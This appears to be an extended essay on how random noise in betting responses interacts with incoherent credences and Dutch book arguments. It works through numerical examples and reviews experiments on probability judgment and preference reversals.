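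When responses are noisy, we can measure stakes by the tickets the bookie offers or only by those the agent buys, a choice that doesn't arise for fixed responses. At a price of 0.60, the incoherent agent with t = 0.05 buys one ticket on average out of two and loses 0.10. The coherent agent buys only 0.24 tickets on average and loses 0.024. Both lose 0.10 per ticket bought, and the incoherent agent loses more only because it buys more often. Dividing losses by the number of tickets bought therefore hides the whole difference between them.

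### Can the extra loss be charged to incoherence?

At t = 0.05 the incoherent agent loses 0.100 and the coherent one loses 0.028. We can't divide the incoherent agent's loss between noise and incoherence without deciding which to remove first, because the effect of each depends on the other. Becoming coherent would save her 0.072 at this noise level, but 0.20 if her responses were fixed. Adding this much noise to fixed responses makes a coherent agent lose 0.028 more and an incoherent one lose 0.10 less.

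They interact because the bookie tailors his price to his customer. Suppose instead that the price of each ticket is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 dollar, and that H has a chance of 0.5. An agent then does worse than she could have whenever she buys a ticket for more than 0.50 or refuses one that costs less. Her average loss per ticket is half the squared distance between her switching price and 0.50, plus half the variance of her errors.

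Over both tickets, switching prices of 0.60 and 0.60 cost her 1.0 cent with no noise. Noise of t = 0.05 costs a coherent agent with switching prices of 0.50 about 0.8 cents. An agent with both defects loses 1.8 cents, so the two losses add up here. But she loses the 1.0 cent because her prices are far from the chances, and a coherent agent can lose more for the same reason. Fixed prices of 0.70 and 0.30, which are coherent, would cost her 4 cents.

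Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* raises a related difficulty for treating the size of a Dutch book as a measure of practical value. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his credences are 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. Moving both towards 0.5 would reduce the sure loss a bookie could inflict. Suppose he then chooses between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the real chances, their expected payoffs are 3.8 and 4.6. With a credence of 0.2 in heads he takes the second option, but once that credence passes one third he takes the first, which is worse. Raising his credence in tails towards 0.8 would reduce the sure loss just as well without this drawback.

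Konek prefers to measure practical value with strictly proper scoring rules, which penalise credences so that an agent with coherent credences expects her own to receive the smallest penalty. The usual example is a penalty equal to the squared distance from the truth, which is closely related to the calculation with random prices. By this measure, noise can easily matter more than incoherence. In Monroe's simulations of choices between gambles, features of the model unrelated to preferences, such as noise, tended to affect estimated welfare more than the preferences did.

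*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) bears on whether being nearly coherent is worth much. It shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make credences more accurate, given suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy.

Babic (2020) objects to advice of this kind. According to De Bona and Staffel, he considers incoherent agents who update on new information by a version of the standard rule without renormalising, and he argues that the results count against telling people to approximate ideal credences. His objection concerns accuracy rather than betting losses, so there are no stakes to normalise.

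Updating can make a small incoherence worse. Suppose an agent has credence 0.04 in "A and B", 0.04 in "not-A and B" and 0.10 in B, which puts her 0.02 away from coherence. If she learns B and divides by her old credence in it, as the standard rule requires, her credences in A and not-A both become 0.4, which is 0.20 away. De Bona and Staffel reply that she should choose an update that adds nothing to the sure loss she already faces, such as moving to 0.5 and 0.5. That would make her coherent, but if she doesn't update in this way, a bookie may be able to take much more from her later than he could now.

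### Criticising an agent for noise she can't remove

A coherent agent who buys both tickets by accident may have been unable to prevent it. If so, and if people are obliged to do only what they can do, she has broken no obligation. We can still call her disposition worse than a less noisy one. Similarly, De Bona and Staffel describe their standard as a way to tell better updates from worse ones, not as advice that an incoherent thinker could directly follow. Monroe quotes a similar thought from the economist Jacob Marschak, who granted that village carpenters may depart from Euclid's geometry but thought they would do better to follow it.

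She may also have some control over how much money she loses to noise. She could think for longer when the stakes are high, or buy only tickets that seem underpriced by some margin. If the coherent agent with t = 0.05 insists on a margin of ten cents, her switching prices for buying fall to 0.40, and the most the bookie can take on average by selling her the two tickets falls from 2.8 cents to about half a cent. But she will then buy a ticket worth 0.50 at a price of 0.45 only 27 per cent of the time, instead of 73 per cent. Whether the margin is sensible depends on how often she meets bookies, so an agent who doesn't use one isn't necessarily careless.

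The two agents would also judge their purchases differently. The coherent agent valued each ticket at 0.50, so she will regard each purchase at 0.55 as a slip. The incoherent agent valued each ticket at 0.60, so she will defend each purchase and can object only to the pair. She lost money by following her valuations, whereas the coherent agent lost it by departing from hers. We therefore have a reason to criticise the incoherent agent's valuations that doesn't apply to the coherent agent's, even when their average losses are the same.

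The incoherent agent isn't necessarily more to blame than the coherent one. De Bona and Staffel cite a large body of psychological research in which people's credences violate the probability axioms, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely. Many of these people may be no more able to remove their incoherence than their noise. If the coherent agent's accidental purchases are excused because it can't do better, some incoherent credences should be excused for the same reason.

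## Which feature of a noisy disposition should count as the credence?

To test credences for coherence, we need a number for each proposition. If an agent has fixed responses and answers honestly, the probability she states for H, the highest price she will pay for a ticket worth $1 if H is true, and her credence in H are all the same number. If her responses are noisy, these numbers can differ, and one set of them can be coherent while another isn't. Before calling a noisy agent incoherent, we therefore have to decide which feature of her disposition is her credence.

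One candidate is the agent's *switching price*, the price at which she buys a bet half the time. If she draws her credences at random, this is their median. An experimenter can find it by raising the price after each purchase and lowering it after each refusal until the price settles.

The experimenter could instead ask her many times what the ticket is worth and take the *mean stated price*. To encourage honest answers, he can draw a price at random each time and sell her the ticket at that price if it is below her stated price.

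On the sampling hypothesis, the agent's credence in H is a *sampling propensity*, the tendency of her internal model to generate situations in which H is true. Nobody can observe this propensity directly. An experimenter has to infer it from her answers by assuming something about how many samples she takes and how she turns them into an answer.

We could also treat the whole distribution of her responses, rather than a single number, as her state of belief. The distribution includes the probability of each combination of answers, so the experimenter would have to ask about several propositions together, many times.

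### When medians and means disagree

Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and that an agent is equally likely to draw any of three credence functions.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| One third of the time | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| One third of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

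All three functions are coherent. She always buys a ticket on A if it costs less than 0.20, and buys it one time in three if it costs between 0.20 and 0.60. Her chance of buying therefore drops below one half at 0.20, which we can take as her switching price. The same is true of B and C, so her switching prices add up to only 0.60.

An agent with a fixed credence of 0.2 in each outcome would sell the bookie all three tickets at 0.25 each. She would take in 0.75, pay out 1.00 and lose 0.25 whatever happened. The noisy agent can sell all three only if she makes a fresh draw for each ticket. She then sells each one with probability 2/3, so she sells all three with probability 8/27, or about 0.30. If she makes a single draw, she always keeps the ticket on the outcome to which she gives 0.6, so she never sells all three. Her switching prices are the same whether she makes one draw or three.

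Her mean credences are coherent, but they predict her bets poorly. An agent with a fixed credence of 1/3 in each outcome would sell none of the tickets at 0.25. The noisy agent sells two on average and has an expected loss of about 17 cents whichever outcome happens.

Sampling can make the switching price even less informative. Suppose an agent's internal model generates A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, and her credence is again the proportion of her samples in which a ticket would pay. Her mean credence is 1/3 however many samples she takes, but her switching price rises and falls as the number of samples increases.

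| Samples | Switching price of each ticket | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

If we judged by her switching prices, we would say she overvalues the tickets with two samples, undervalues them with four and overvalues them again with five, even though her model of the world is the same throughout.

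### Why averages stay coherent and medians may not

The means in the first table had to be coherent, because any average of coherent credence functions is coherent. Let the agent draw the function pᵢ with probability wᵢ, where the wᵢ add up to 1, and let m(X) be her mean credence in X:

m(X) = w₁p₁(X) + ... + wₙpₙ(X).

Every term is zero or more, so m(X) is never negative. If X is a tautology, each pᵢ(X) is 1, so m(X) = w₁ + ... + wₙ = 1. If X and Y can't both be true, each pᵢ(X or Y) equals pᵢ(X) + pᵢ(Y). Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives m(X or Y) = m(X) + m(Y), so m satisfies all three axioms.

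Medians of coherent credences also satisfy the first two axioms, but the median of a sum may not equal the sum of the medians. In the example, the agent's credence in "A or B" is 0.8 on two draws and 0.4 on the third, so its median is 0.8, while the medians for A and B add up to only 0.4. Each of her three credence functions is coherent, so the medians would add up if one of them gave the middle value for A, for B and for "A or B", but none does.

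With only two outcomes, the medians always add up to 1. A coherent credence in not-H is 1 minus the credence in H, so the function that gives the middle value for one also gives it for the other. An experimenter who offered only tickets on H and on not-H would therefore never discover that medians can fail to add up to 1 when there are more outcomes.

The converse of the result about averages is false. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in both H and not-H half the time, and 0.4 in both the other half. Her mean credences are both 0.5, which is coherent, although she is incoherent on every draw. If the mean counts as her credence, her two kinds of error cancel and she has nothing to correct.

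Averaging can also create a conflict between conditional and unconditional credences. Suppose that half the time an agent has credence 0.8 in rain and 0.75 in a late train given rain, and the other half she has 0.2 and 0.25. Her credences are coherent each time, and her credence in "rain and a late train" is either 0.60 or 0.05, with a mean of 0.325. Dividing this by her mean credence in rain, 0.5, gives 0.65, but her mean conditional credence is 0.5.

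### Why mean estimates can be incoherent

If the agent acts on random credences, the bookie can find her mean credence without asking her to state any. He offers her each ticket at a random price, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 dollar. When her credence is 0.6, she buys 60 per cent of the time, and likewise for other credences, so the share of the offered tickets she buys equals her mean credence.

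This method fails for an agent who trembles. Suppose she values tickets on A, B and C at 1/3 each, but one time in five she chooses at random. She then buys nine times in ten below that price and one time in ten above it. If prices are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, she buys each ticket with probability 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.367. The three probabilities add up to 1.10, although her valuations add up to 1. Her switching prices are still 1/3, so the median is the better guide in this case.

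Stated estimates can go wrong in the same way. In the model that Costello and Watts (2012) propose in *Surprisingly Rational*, people judge how probable an event is by counting the remembered episodes in which it happened. Each time they check an episode, they misread it with probability d, so they count some episodes in which the event didn't happen and miss some in which it did. If the event happened in a proportion p of the episodes, the mean estimate is

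p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

The mean estimate has the same form as the share of tickets that the trembling agent buys, because random mistakes pull both numbers towards one half. With d = 0.25, a true proportion of 0.2 gives a mean estimate of 0.35, and a true proportion of 0.6 gives 0.55.

For H and not-H, the errors cancel and the mean estimates sum to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1. For three exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, they sum to (1 − 2d) + 3d = 1 + d. With d = 0.25, proportions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 produce mean estimates of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.35, which sum to 1.25. The episodes themselves are consistent with each other, and the only fault is random misreading.

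Costello and Watts tested the model by asking people about the weather on a random day in Ireland. In their first experiment, 83 people gave estimates for 12 pairs of descriptions, such as "cloudy" and "cold". For each pair, they judged the two descriptions separately, then in combinations such as "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". By the probability axioms, the first two estimates should add up to the same total as the last two. The model predicts that the average estimates will also do this, because each total contains two estimates and so the same amount of error.

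The average difference was 0.66 points on a scale of 100. Yet people committed the conjunction fallacy, rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, in 49 per cent of cases. In 51 per cent, they rated a disjunction as less probable than one of its parts. Most of the incoherence in individual answers therefore did not show up in this average.

The second experiment also included combinations in which the errors shouldn't cancel. The 66 people whose answers were analysed judged descriptions such as "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy", which together should be as probable as "cold". The sum of their two estimates exceeded the single one by an average of 26.5 points. In the four combinations with one error left over, the average excess ranged from 22.5 to 26.5 points, and in the two combinations with two left over it was 48.7 and 52.7. A misreading rate of about 0.25 accounts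 for all six averages.

The combinations that should have cancelled did so less closely this time, with one averaging −3.90 and the other +3.82. Their combined average was almost exactly zero, but each is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the 594 values behind it as independent. A later version of the model allows for these deviations by assuming that people misread "and" and "or" descriptions more often than simple ones.

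People with higher estimated misreading rates also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a high estimate for "cold and windy" raises both measures.

An experimenter who treated mean estimates as credences would call these people incoherent by a wide margin. On Costello and Watts's account, these people have coherent information but read it noisily. But applying the model to every proposition gives a tautology a mean estimate of only 0.75 when d = 0.25. People presumably judge tautologies without counting episodes, and Costello and Watts allow that conscious checking sometimes overrides the count.

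### Incoherent estimates without misreading

This pattern can arise without misreading. In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) derive it from a seemingly sensible way of handling small samples. Their example is a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. A person who can recall only one throw, which knocked the coconut down, would be rash to conclude that every throw will succeed. If she instead adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, her estimate of the chance of success is 2/3.

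More generally, the person takes N samples, finds the event in k of them, and adds β imaginary cases on each side. Her estimate is (k + β)/(N + 2β). This is what Bayes's rule recommends if her initial opinion about the event's probability has a certain symmetrical shape, known as a Beta(β, β) distribution. Since k is pN on average, her mean estimate is

(pN + β)/(N + 2β) = (1 − 2d)p + d, where d = β/(N + 2β).

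This is the formula for misread memories, with d now measuring how far she hedges. For three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, the mean estimates again add up to 1 + d. If β is 1, a d of 0.25 would require only two samples. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β at 0.27, based on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in English texts. At that value, even a single sample gives a d of only about 0.18, so this hedging alone would not explain a rate as high as 0.25.

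If she uses the same samples for all three outcomes, her estimates add up to 1 + d every time, not just on average, because the three counts always add up to N. With ten samples and β = 1, she always values the three tickets at a total of 13/12 dollars, or about $1.08.

Zhu and colleagues accept that such estimates can be exploited, but argue that the gain in accuracy outweighs this. They point out that a person who draws separate samples for each question will rarely be coherent anyway, even if she simply reports the proportions. We can check this argument with the earlier agent, who posts prices and lets the bookie choose whether to buy or sell. The next table gives her average guaranteed loss on three tickets if her model generates each outcome with probability 1/3 and she bases each price on ten samples.

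| Price of a ticket that pays in k of 10 samples | Same samples for all three | Separate samples for each |
|---|---|---|
| k/10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| (k + 1)/12 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| (k + 2/3)/12 | 0 | 0.17 |

Coherent mean prices don't guarantee smaller losses. With separate samples, the agent who hedges loses slightly less than the one who reports plain proportions, even though only the latter has coherent mean prices. The hedging agent's prices are too high on average, but they vary less, which more than makes up for it.

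The last row shows that she can gain accuracy without giving up coherence. Adding 2/3 to each count instead of 1 lowers each price by a third of the excess, so the prices add up to 1 whenever she uses the same samples. It also reduces their average total squared distance from the model's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar coherent rule, in which the number of imaginary cases depends on the type of question. They suggest that people don't use it because real questions are ambiguous. If success at the coconut shy means both knocking the coconut down and leaving it intact, the question concerns a conjunction and the coherent rule requires a different adjustment, so it is simpler to use one adjustment for every question.

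### What the whole distribution adds

The two models predict the same mean estimates for simple events, but different mean estimates for conditional probabilities. The misreading account predicts that certain combinations of conditional and unconditional estimates still average zero. The Bayesian sampler moves a conditional estimate towards one half like any other estimate, so the averages of these combinations can differ from zero when two events are strongly related.

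Zhu and colleagues tested this with 59 people, using four such combinations for each pair of weather descriptions. For "icy" and "frosty", both uncommon in England, all four averages were above zero, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. For "normal" and "typical", both common, all four were below zero, three of them significantly. Judged by average answers, the Bayesian sampler was the best model for 40 people, misreading for 18 and plain proportions for one.

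Another experiment, with 84 people, used less closely related pairs, such as "cold" and "rainy". It gave no clear evidence that the combinations differed from zero. The Bayesian sampler was the best model for 52 people, and the misreading model was best for the other 32.

The results were less clear when Zhu and colleagues fitted the full spread of each person's answers instead of the averages. The Bayesian sampler fit better in both experiments if they allowed at most 17 samples per answer. If they allowed more, the two models fit about equally well in the first experiment, and the misreading model fit better in the second. Models that predict nearly the same mean for a person can therefore predict different variation around it. The original misreading model, for example, predicts that estimates vary equally for all events, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Sundh and colleagues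 that estimates vary most near one half.

Neither set of fits shows that people's underlying probabilities are coherent, because Zhu and colleagues considered only coherent probabilities when estimating them from the answers. A good fit therefore means that coherent probabilities could have produced the answers, but incoherent ones might have done so as well.

Even the full distribution of answers to each question, taken separately, can leave out what matters. For example, each of two agents might make a single draw for all her answers.

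| | Half the time: H, not-H | Half the time: H, not-H | Mean of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coherent | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Never coherent | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both agents state 0.6 for H half the time and 0.4 the other half, and the same for not-H. They have the same means, medians and acceptance curves, and differ only in how they pair their answers for H with their answers for not-H. So to know whether an agent is coherent whenever she acts, we need the joint distribution of her responses. Estimating it takes a lot of data, and the statistical tests have their own difficulties.

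Treating this distribution as her credence would also change what coherence means. A distribution over credence functions doesn't give a single number for H, so we can't compare it with a price or check whether it and a number for not-H sum to 1. We can ask whether every function she might draw is coherent or whether their average is, but these are different standards, and the agent in the second row meets only the one for averages.

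### Are sampling propensities coherent automatically?

Icard argues that if credences are sampling propensities, they can't violate the probability axioms. An internal model that generates H in 60 per cent of situations generates not-H in the other 40 per cent. The propensities for "A or B" and for every other combination follow from the same model, so they are consistent too. He concludes that the question of whether these probabilities *ought* to satisfy the axioms doesn't arise.

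An agent can still behave incoherently. Suppose she values a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H at 0.60 each, however many samples she takes. No single model has those propensities, but she may build one model when asked whether the train will be late and another when asked whether it will be on time. Each model is coherent by itself. On Icard's view, her credences don't break the axioms, and her mistake is to use two models where she should use one. A person can also use a coherent model badly, as people may have done with the words ending in "ing". In both cases, the criticism applies to the choice of model or procedure rather than to the credences.

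One could object that sampling propensities are not degrees of belief. Philosophers who use the Dutch book argument want to know what rational degrees of belief are like, and they assume that people's actual degrees of belief may violate the probability axioms. If sampling propensities can't violate them, they would seem to be something else. A roulette wheel's propensities also satisfy the axioms, but that doesn't make the wheel rational.

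Icard replies that both sides are talking about the same ordinary states of mind. He quotes Christensen, who introduces degrees of belief by saying that he is more confident that the sun will set tonight than that he will eat Italian sausages. The example shows that some beliefs are stronger than others, but not that they have numerical strengths. Ramsey and de Finetti obtained numbers from preferences and bets. A philosopher who doesn't want to define credence in terms of behaviour needs another account of what the numbers mean, and sampling propensities provide one.

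Icard adds that the propensities count as credences only if they reflect how likely things seem to the agent, respond to evidence, and combine with her desires to guide her actions. A roulette wheel meets none of these conditions. The agent can't introspect her propensities, but this doesn't disqualify them, since people often can't introspect the credences that a theorist infers from their preferences either.

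These conditions can be hard to apply. Icard discusses a proposal by Lieder and colleagues that people sample extreme outcomes far more often than they expect them to happen, so as not to overlook a disaster. A hiker who meets a snake may immediately imagine a poisonous bite, although on reflection she thinks the snake is probably harmless. If her credence is her sampling propensity, she is nearly certain of danger. Icard is inclined to accept this, because imagining the bite makes her step back. But if she kept imagining the snake reciting Shakespeare, and this didn't affect what she did, he wouldn't count that as a credence. He leaves open how to distinguish such cases in general.

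He argues reasonably in his reply that sampling propensities are one kind of credence. He also accepts that other norms may apply to betting odds and to other kinds of subjective probability, and the Dutch book argument is about what an agent will pay. The agent who adds one imaginary case on each side values three tickets at $1.08 in total, although her model gives them probabilities that add up to 1. If her credences are her propensities, they are coherent, but they determine her prices only when combined with a rule for turning samples into estimates. The estimates she acts on do determine her prices, but counting them as her credences would not guarantee that her credences are coherent.

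## Can incoherent dispositions be told apart from noise in a record of choices?

Suppose a customer buys a ticket on H and a ticket on not-H at 0.55 each, and we know nothing else about her. She has lost ten cents for certain, but she may still be coherent. With a random error of t = 0.05, a coherent agent who values each ticket at 0.50 buys both 7 per cent of the time, and an incoherent agent who values each at 0.60 buys both 53 per cent of the time. The incoherent agent is therefore about seven times as likely to buy both. If only one customer in ten is incoherent in this way and the rest are coherent, this customer is still slightly more likely to be coherent. The evidence for incoherence is weaker still if the alternative is an agent whose credence in H is drawn afresh for each ticket, as either 0.7 or 0.3, since that agent buys both a quarter of the time.

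A long record of choices can show more than a short one, because coherence limits how often an agent can buy each ticket, however much its credences vary.

### A test with two tickets

Suppose that every response comes from a coherent credence function, drawn at random from one fixed distribution. Let p be the credence in H on a given draw. The agent buys a ticket on H at price x if p is greater than x. Her credence in not-H is 1 − p, so she buys a ticket on not-H at price y if 1 − p is greater than y, which means that p is less than 1 − y. If the two prices add up to 1 or more, then 1 − y is no greater than x, and no value of p leads her to buy both. Therefore

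P(she buys H at x) + P(she buys not-H at y) ≤ 1 whenever x + y ≥ 1.

This holds whether she makes one draw for both tickets or a fresh draw for each, because it depends only on how often she buys each ticket. With fresh draws she may well buy both, even though no single draw would lead her to buy both.

At a price of 0.55 with t = 0.05, the agent who values each ticket at 0.60 buys each with probability 0.731. The two probabilities add up to 1.462, so she fails the test. The agent who values each at 0.50 buys each with probability 0.269. Her total is 0.538, so she passes.

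The derivation doesn't strictly cover these two agents, because they have random errors rather than random credences. But a coherent agent with random errors also passes if her errors are symmetrical and equally large for both tickets, because whenever she is more likely than not to buy one ticket, she is at least as likely to refuse the other. A coherent agent who trembles equally often on both tickets passes for the same reason.

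Unequal noise can make a coherent agent look incoherent. Suppose she values the ticket on H at 0.60 and the ticket on not-H at 0.40, but finds negations confusing, so that the noise parameter t is 0.01 for the first ticket and 0.20 for the second. At a price of 0.55 she buys them with probabilities 0.993 and 0.321, which add up to 1.31. A change of evidence can have the same effect. Suppose her credence in H is 0.7 in the morning and 0.3 in the afternoon. If the bookie offers only tickets on H in the morning and only tickets on not-H in the afternoon, she buys everything he offers. An experimenter can guard against the effect of changing evidence by mixing the two kinds of offer in random order.

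The test can also miss incoherence. An agent who values both tickets at 0.60 buys each only 27 per cent of the time at a price of 0.65, so she passes. She fails only at prices between 0.50 and 0.60. An agent who values each ticket at 0.40 passes at every price in the test, because she undervalues the tickets, but a matching test on refusals can detect her incoherence. If the prices add up to less than 1, coherent credences can't make both tickets worth refusing, so a coherent agent's two probabilities of refusal can't add up to more than 1. At a price of 0.45, this agent refuses each ticket with probability 0.731, so she fails.

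### How many offers the test needs

An experimenter sees frequencies, not probabilities, so the observed total may exceed 1 by chance. Suppose that an agent buys each ticket with probability 0.55, and that the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the excess, with at most a 5 per cent chance of condemning an agent whose probabilities add up to 1. If n is the number of offers of each ticket and the responses are independent, the usual approximation gives

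n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.10²,

or about 306 offers of each ticket. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. For the agent who buys with probability 0.731, about 14 offers of each ticket are enough. For one who buys with probability 0.51, the experimenter needs more than 7,000.

Choosing a better price can avoid most of this work. With t = 0.05, an agent who buys at 0.55 with probability 0.55 values each ticket at about 0.56. If the experimenter charges 0.50 instead, she buys each ticket 77 per cent of the time, and about a dozen offers of each ticket are enough. The prices still add up to 1, so a coherent agent still can't exceed the limit.

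If the agent remembers her earlier answers or her credence drifts slowly, her responses aren't independent, and the calculation makes the experimenter too confident.

### Weighted averages of coherent responses

The same reasoning extends to any finite set of bets at fixed prices. Each coherent credence function determines a pattern of responses, with 1 for each bet accepted and 0 for each bet refused. For the two tickets at 0.55, the possible patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If an agent draws coherent credence functions at random, her acceptance probabilities are an average of the patterns, weighted by how likely she is to produce each one. The three patterns are the corners of a triangle, and the two-ticket test checks whether the agent's pair of acceptance probabilities lies inside it.

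With more bets, the form of the condition depends on the prices. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and the bookie offers a ticket on each at the same price.

| Price of each ticket | What no coherent credence function recommends | Limit on the sum of the three acceptance probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Refusing all three | At least 1 |
| 0.40 | Buying all three | At most 2 |
| 0.55 | Buying two or more | At most 1 |

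Trembles matter more here than they did with two tickets. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, but picks at random one time in five. At a price of 0.55 she buys the three tickets with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 1.1, so she fails the test even though her credences are coherent and never change. An experimenter who knew her tremble rate could raise the limit to 1.1, but one who had to estimate the rate from the same record might mistake real incoherence for trembling.

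Passing doesn't prove that an agent is coherent either. One agent described earlier is equally likely to have credence 0.6 in both H and not-H or 0.4 in both. She buys each ticket at 0.55 with probability one half, so her total is exactly 1 and she passes. She also passes at every other pair of prices. An experimenter could reveal her incoherence by offering both tickets at once. If she makes a single draw for the pair, she buys both half the time, which no coherent credences would justify at these prices.

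Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found the corresponding condition for preferences, under which a person's choice frequencies could come from preference orderings drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Their condition translates directly to bets. For any finite list of responses, with repetitions allowed, the sum of the probabilities with which the agent gives them must not exceed the largest number of responses on the list that a single coherent credence function would give. If the list is "buys the ticket on H at 0.55" and "buys the ticket on not-H at 0.55", that number is 1, which gives the two-ticket test again.

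The condition is necessary because an average can't be greater than the largest number that goes into it. It is also sufficient. If the agent's acceptance probabilities are not a weighted average of the coherent patterns, they form a point outside the shape whose corners are those patterns. Some flat surface, called a separating hyperplane, then has the point on one side and the whole shape on the other. The slope of this surface gives each bet a weight, and the weighted total of the agent's acceptance probabilities is greater than that of every coherent pattern. Because every corner is made of zeros and ones, we can choose whole-number weights. A weight of 3 means that acceptance of the bet appears on the list three times, and a negative weight means that refusal appears instead. The resulting list violates the condition.

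The Dutch book theorem has the same proof, with worlds in place of credence functions. Write down what each ticket pays in each world. For tickets on H and not-H, the payoffs are (1, 0) if H is true and (0, 1) if it is false. Coherent prices are the weighted averages of these payoffs, and the weights are the probabilities of the worlds. If an agent's prices q₁, ..., qₙ are not such an average, a separating hyperplane gives numbers s₁, ..., sₙ for which

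s₁q₁ + ... + sₙqₙ > s₁v₁ + ... + sₙvₙ

in every world, where v₁, ..., vₙ are the payoffs in that world. The bookie sells her sᵢ copies of each ticket, or buys them from her if sᵢ is negative. The left-hand side is what she pays and the right-hand side is what she receives, so she loses in every world. At prices of 0.60 and 0.60, both weights can be 1, and she pays 1.20 for a certain dollar.

So the two results apply the same geometry to different records. A Dutch book shows that no probabilities over worlds could produce the agent's prices, and a failed response test shows that no probabilities over coherent credence functions could produce the recorded frequencies.

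### Are preference reversals just noise?

Experimenters have faced this problem for decades with preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other. Most people who do this choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher, and many researchers took this imbalance as proof that the reversals were not random. Braga objects that nobody had worked out what random reversals would look like.

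The two reversal rates can differ greatly. If everyone prices the safer bet higher only 20 per cent of the time, independently of which bet they choose, then 80 per cent of the people who choose the safer bet reverse, compared with 20 per cent of those who choose the riskier one. These rates are close to the usual finding and don't depend on how many people choose each bet. But the two rates always add up to 100 per cent in this model, while in most of the real experiments they add up to between 70 and 90 per cent.

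Random preferences can also make a person's prices disagree with her choices. In Braga's example, someone has two equally likely preference orderings. On one, the safer bet is worth 1 and the riskier bet 2, and on the other they are worth 3 and 4. She always chooses the riskier bet. But she prices the bets separately, drawing an ordering afresh for each, so a quarter of the time she prices the safer bet at 3 and the riskier one at 2. In general, a person who chooses the safer bet half the time might price it higher anywhere from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent of the time, even if each ordering she draws obeys expected utility theory.

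Braga fitted this model to seven sets of data, two of them from an experiment with auctions. Under one auction rule, the 87 sets of answers included 16 reversals in the usual direction and 15 in the other, and the model fitted perfectly. Under the other rule, the 86 sets of answers included 30 reversals in the usual direction and 7 in the other. The model fitted these perfectly too, but only if people were assumed to choose the safer bet 55 per cent of the time on average and price it higher only 28 per cent of the time. In simulations with more ordinary-looking distributions of preferences, the two figures were usually within ten percentage points of each other.

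Two of the five older datasets contradicted the model once Braga required the second figure to be at least half the first, and neither of those experiments had paid people according to their answers. The other three datasets and the second auction contradicted it only under a stricter limit suggested by the simulations. The verdict therefore depends on which distributions of preferences count as reasonable, and Braga says there is no generally accepted theory of that. A test of random credences would raise the same question, because the weighted-average condition allows any distribution over coherent functions, including some that no one would expect to find in a person.

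Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, avoided some of this difficulty by asking each person the same questions several times. They first show how asking only once can mislead. Suppose 100 people value two bets at the same sum of money and are equally likely to choose either bet. The experimenter happens to offer a larger sum as the alternative to each bet. People still choose the riskier bet over the money 27 per cent of the time, but the safer bet only 7 per cent of the time, because their responses to the riskier bet are noisier. If all the choices are independent, about 12 people will choose the riskier bet over the money, the money over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the riskier one. Only about 3 will make the opposite three choices. A standard statistical test would reject the hypothesis that the two cycles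 are equally common, although everyone's underlying preferences are coherent.

In Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment, 101 participants chose eight times between a 30 per cent chance of £40 and a 70 per cent chance of £15. They also chose four times between each bet and each of several sums of money from £4 to £12. Loomes and Pogrebna used the choices involving money to estimate, for each bet, the sum at which each person was equally likely to take the bet or the cash, which is the counterpart of a switching price. They then checked whether each person usually chose the bet with the higher estimate.

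The second experiment had 184 participants and used a slightly more extreme pair of bets, a 25 per cent chance of £50 and an 80 per cent chance of £12. Participants also stated a value for each bet on four occasions by moving a slider, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The table shows how many people gave valuations that contradicted their usual choice.

| How the experimenters valued the bets | Participants | Reversals in the usual direction | Reversals in the opposite direction |
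|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices, first experiment | 101 | 9 | 1 |
| Repeated choices, second experiment | 184 | 12 | 1 |
| Stated values, second experiment | 184 | 117 | 1 |

Noise can't explain the last row. Of the 184 people, 85 gave the riskier bet a typical value above £12, the most that the safer bet could pay, but chose the safer bet all eight times. Their choices alone, however, were nearly consistent. People who put a high value on one risky bet nearly always put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlation between a person's stated value for a risky bet and the switching price from her choices was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing involve different mental processes, each fairly regular.

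The few reversals that remain in the first two rows are harder to interpret. Splits of 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 are unlikely to arise by chance if both directions are equally likely, and Loomes and Pogrebna accept that there may be a slight tendency towards real inconsistency. But the differences were small, at most £1.50 in the first experiment. With only four repetitions per question, some of these people may have had nearly equal switching prices that were estimated in the wrong order.

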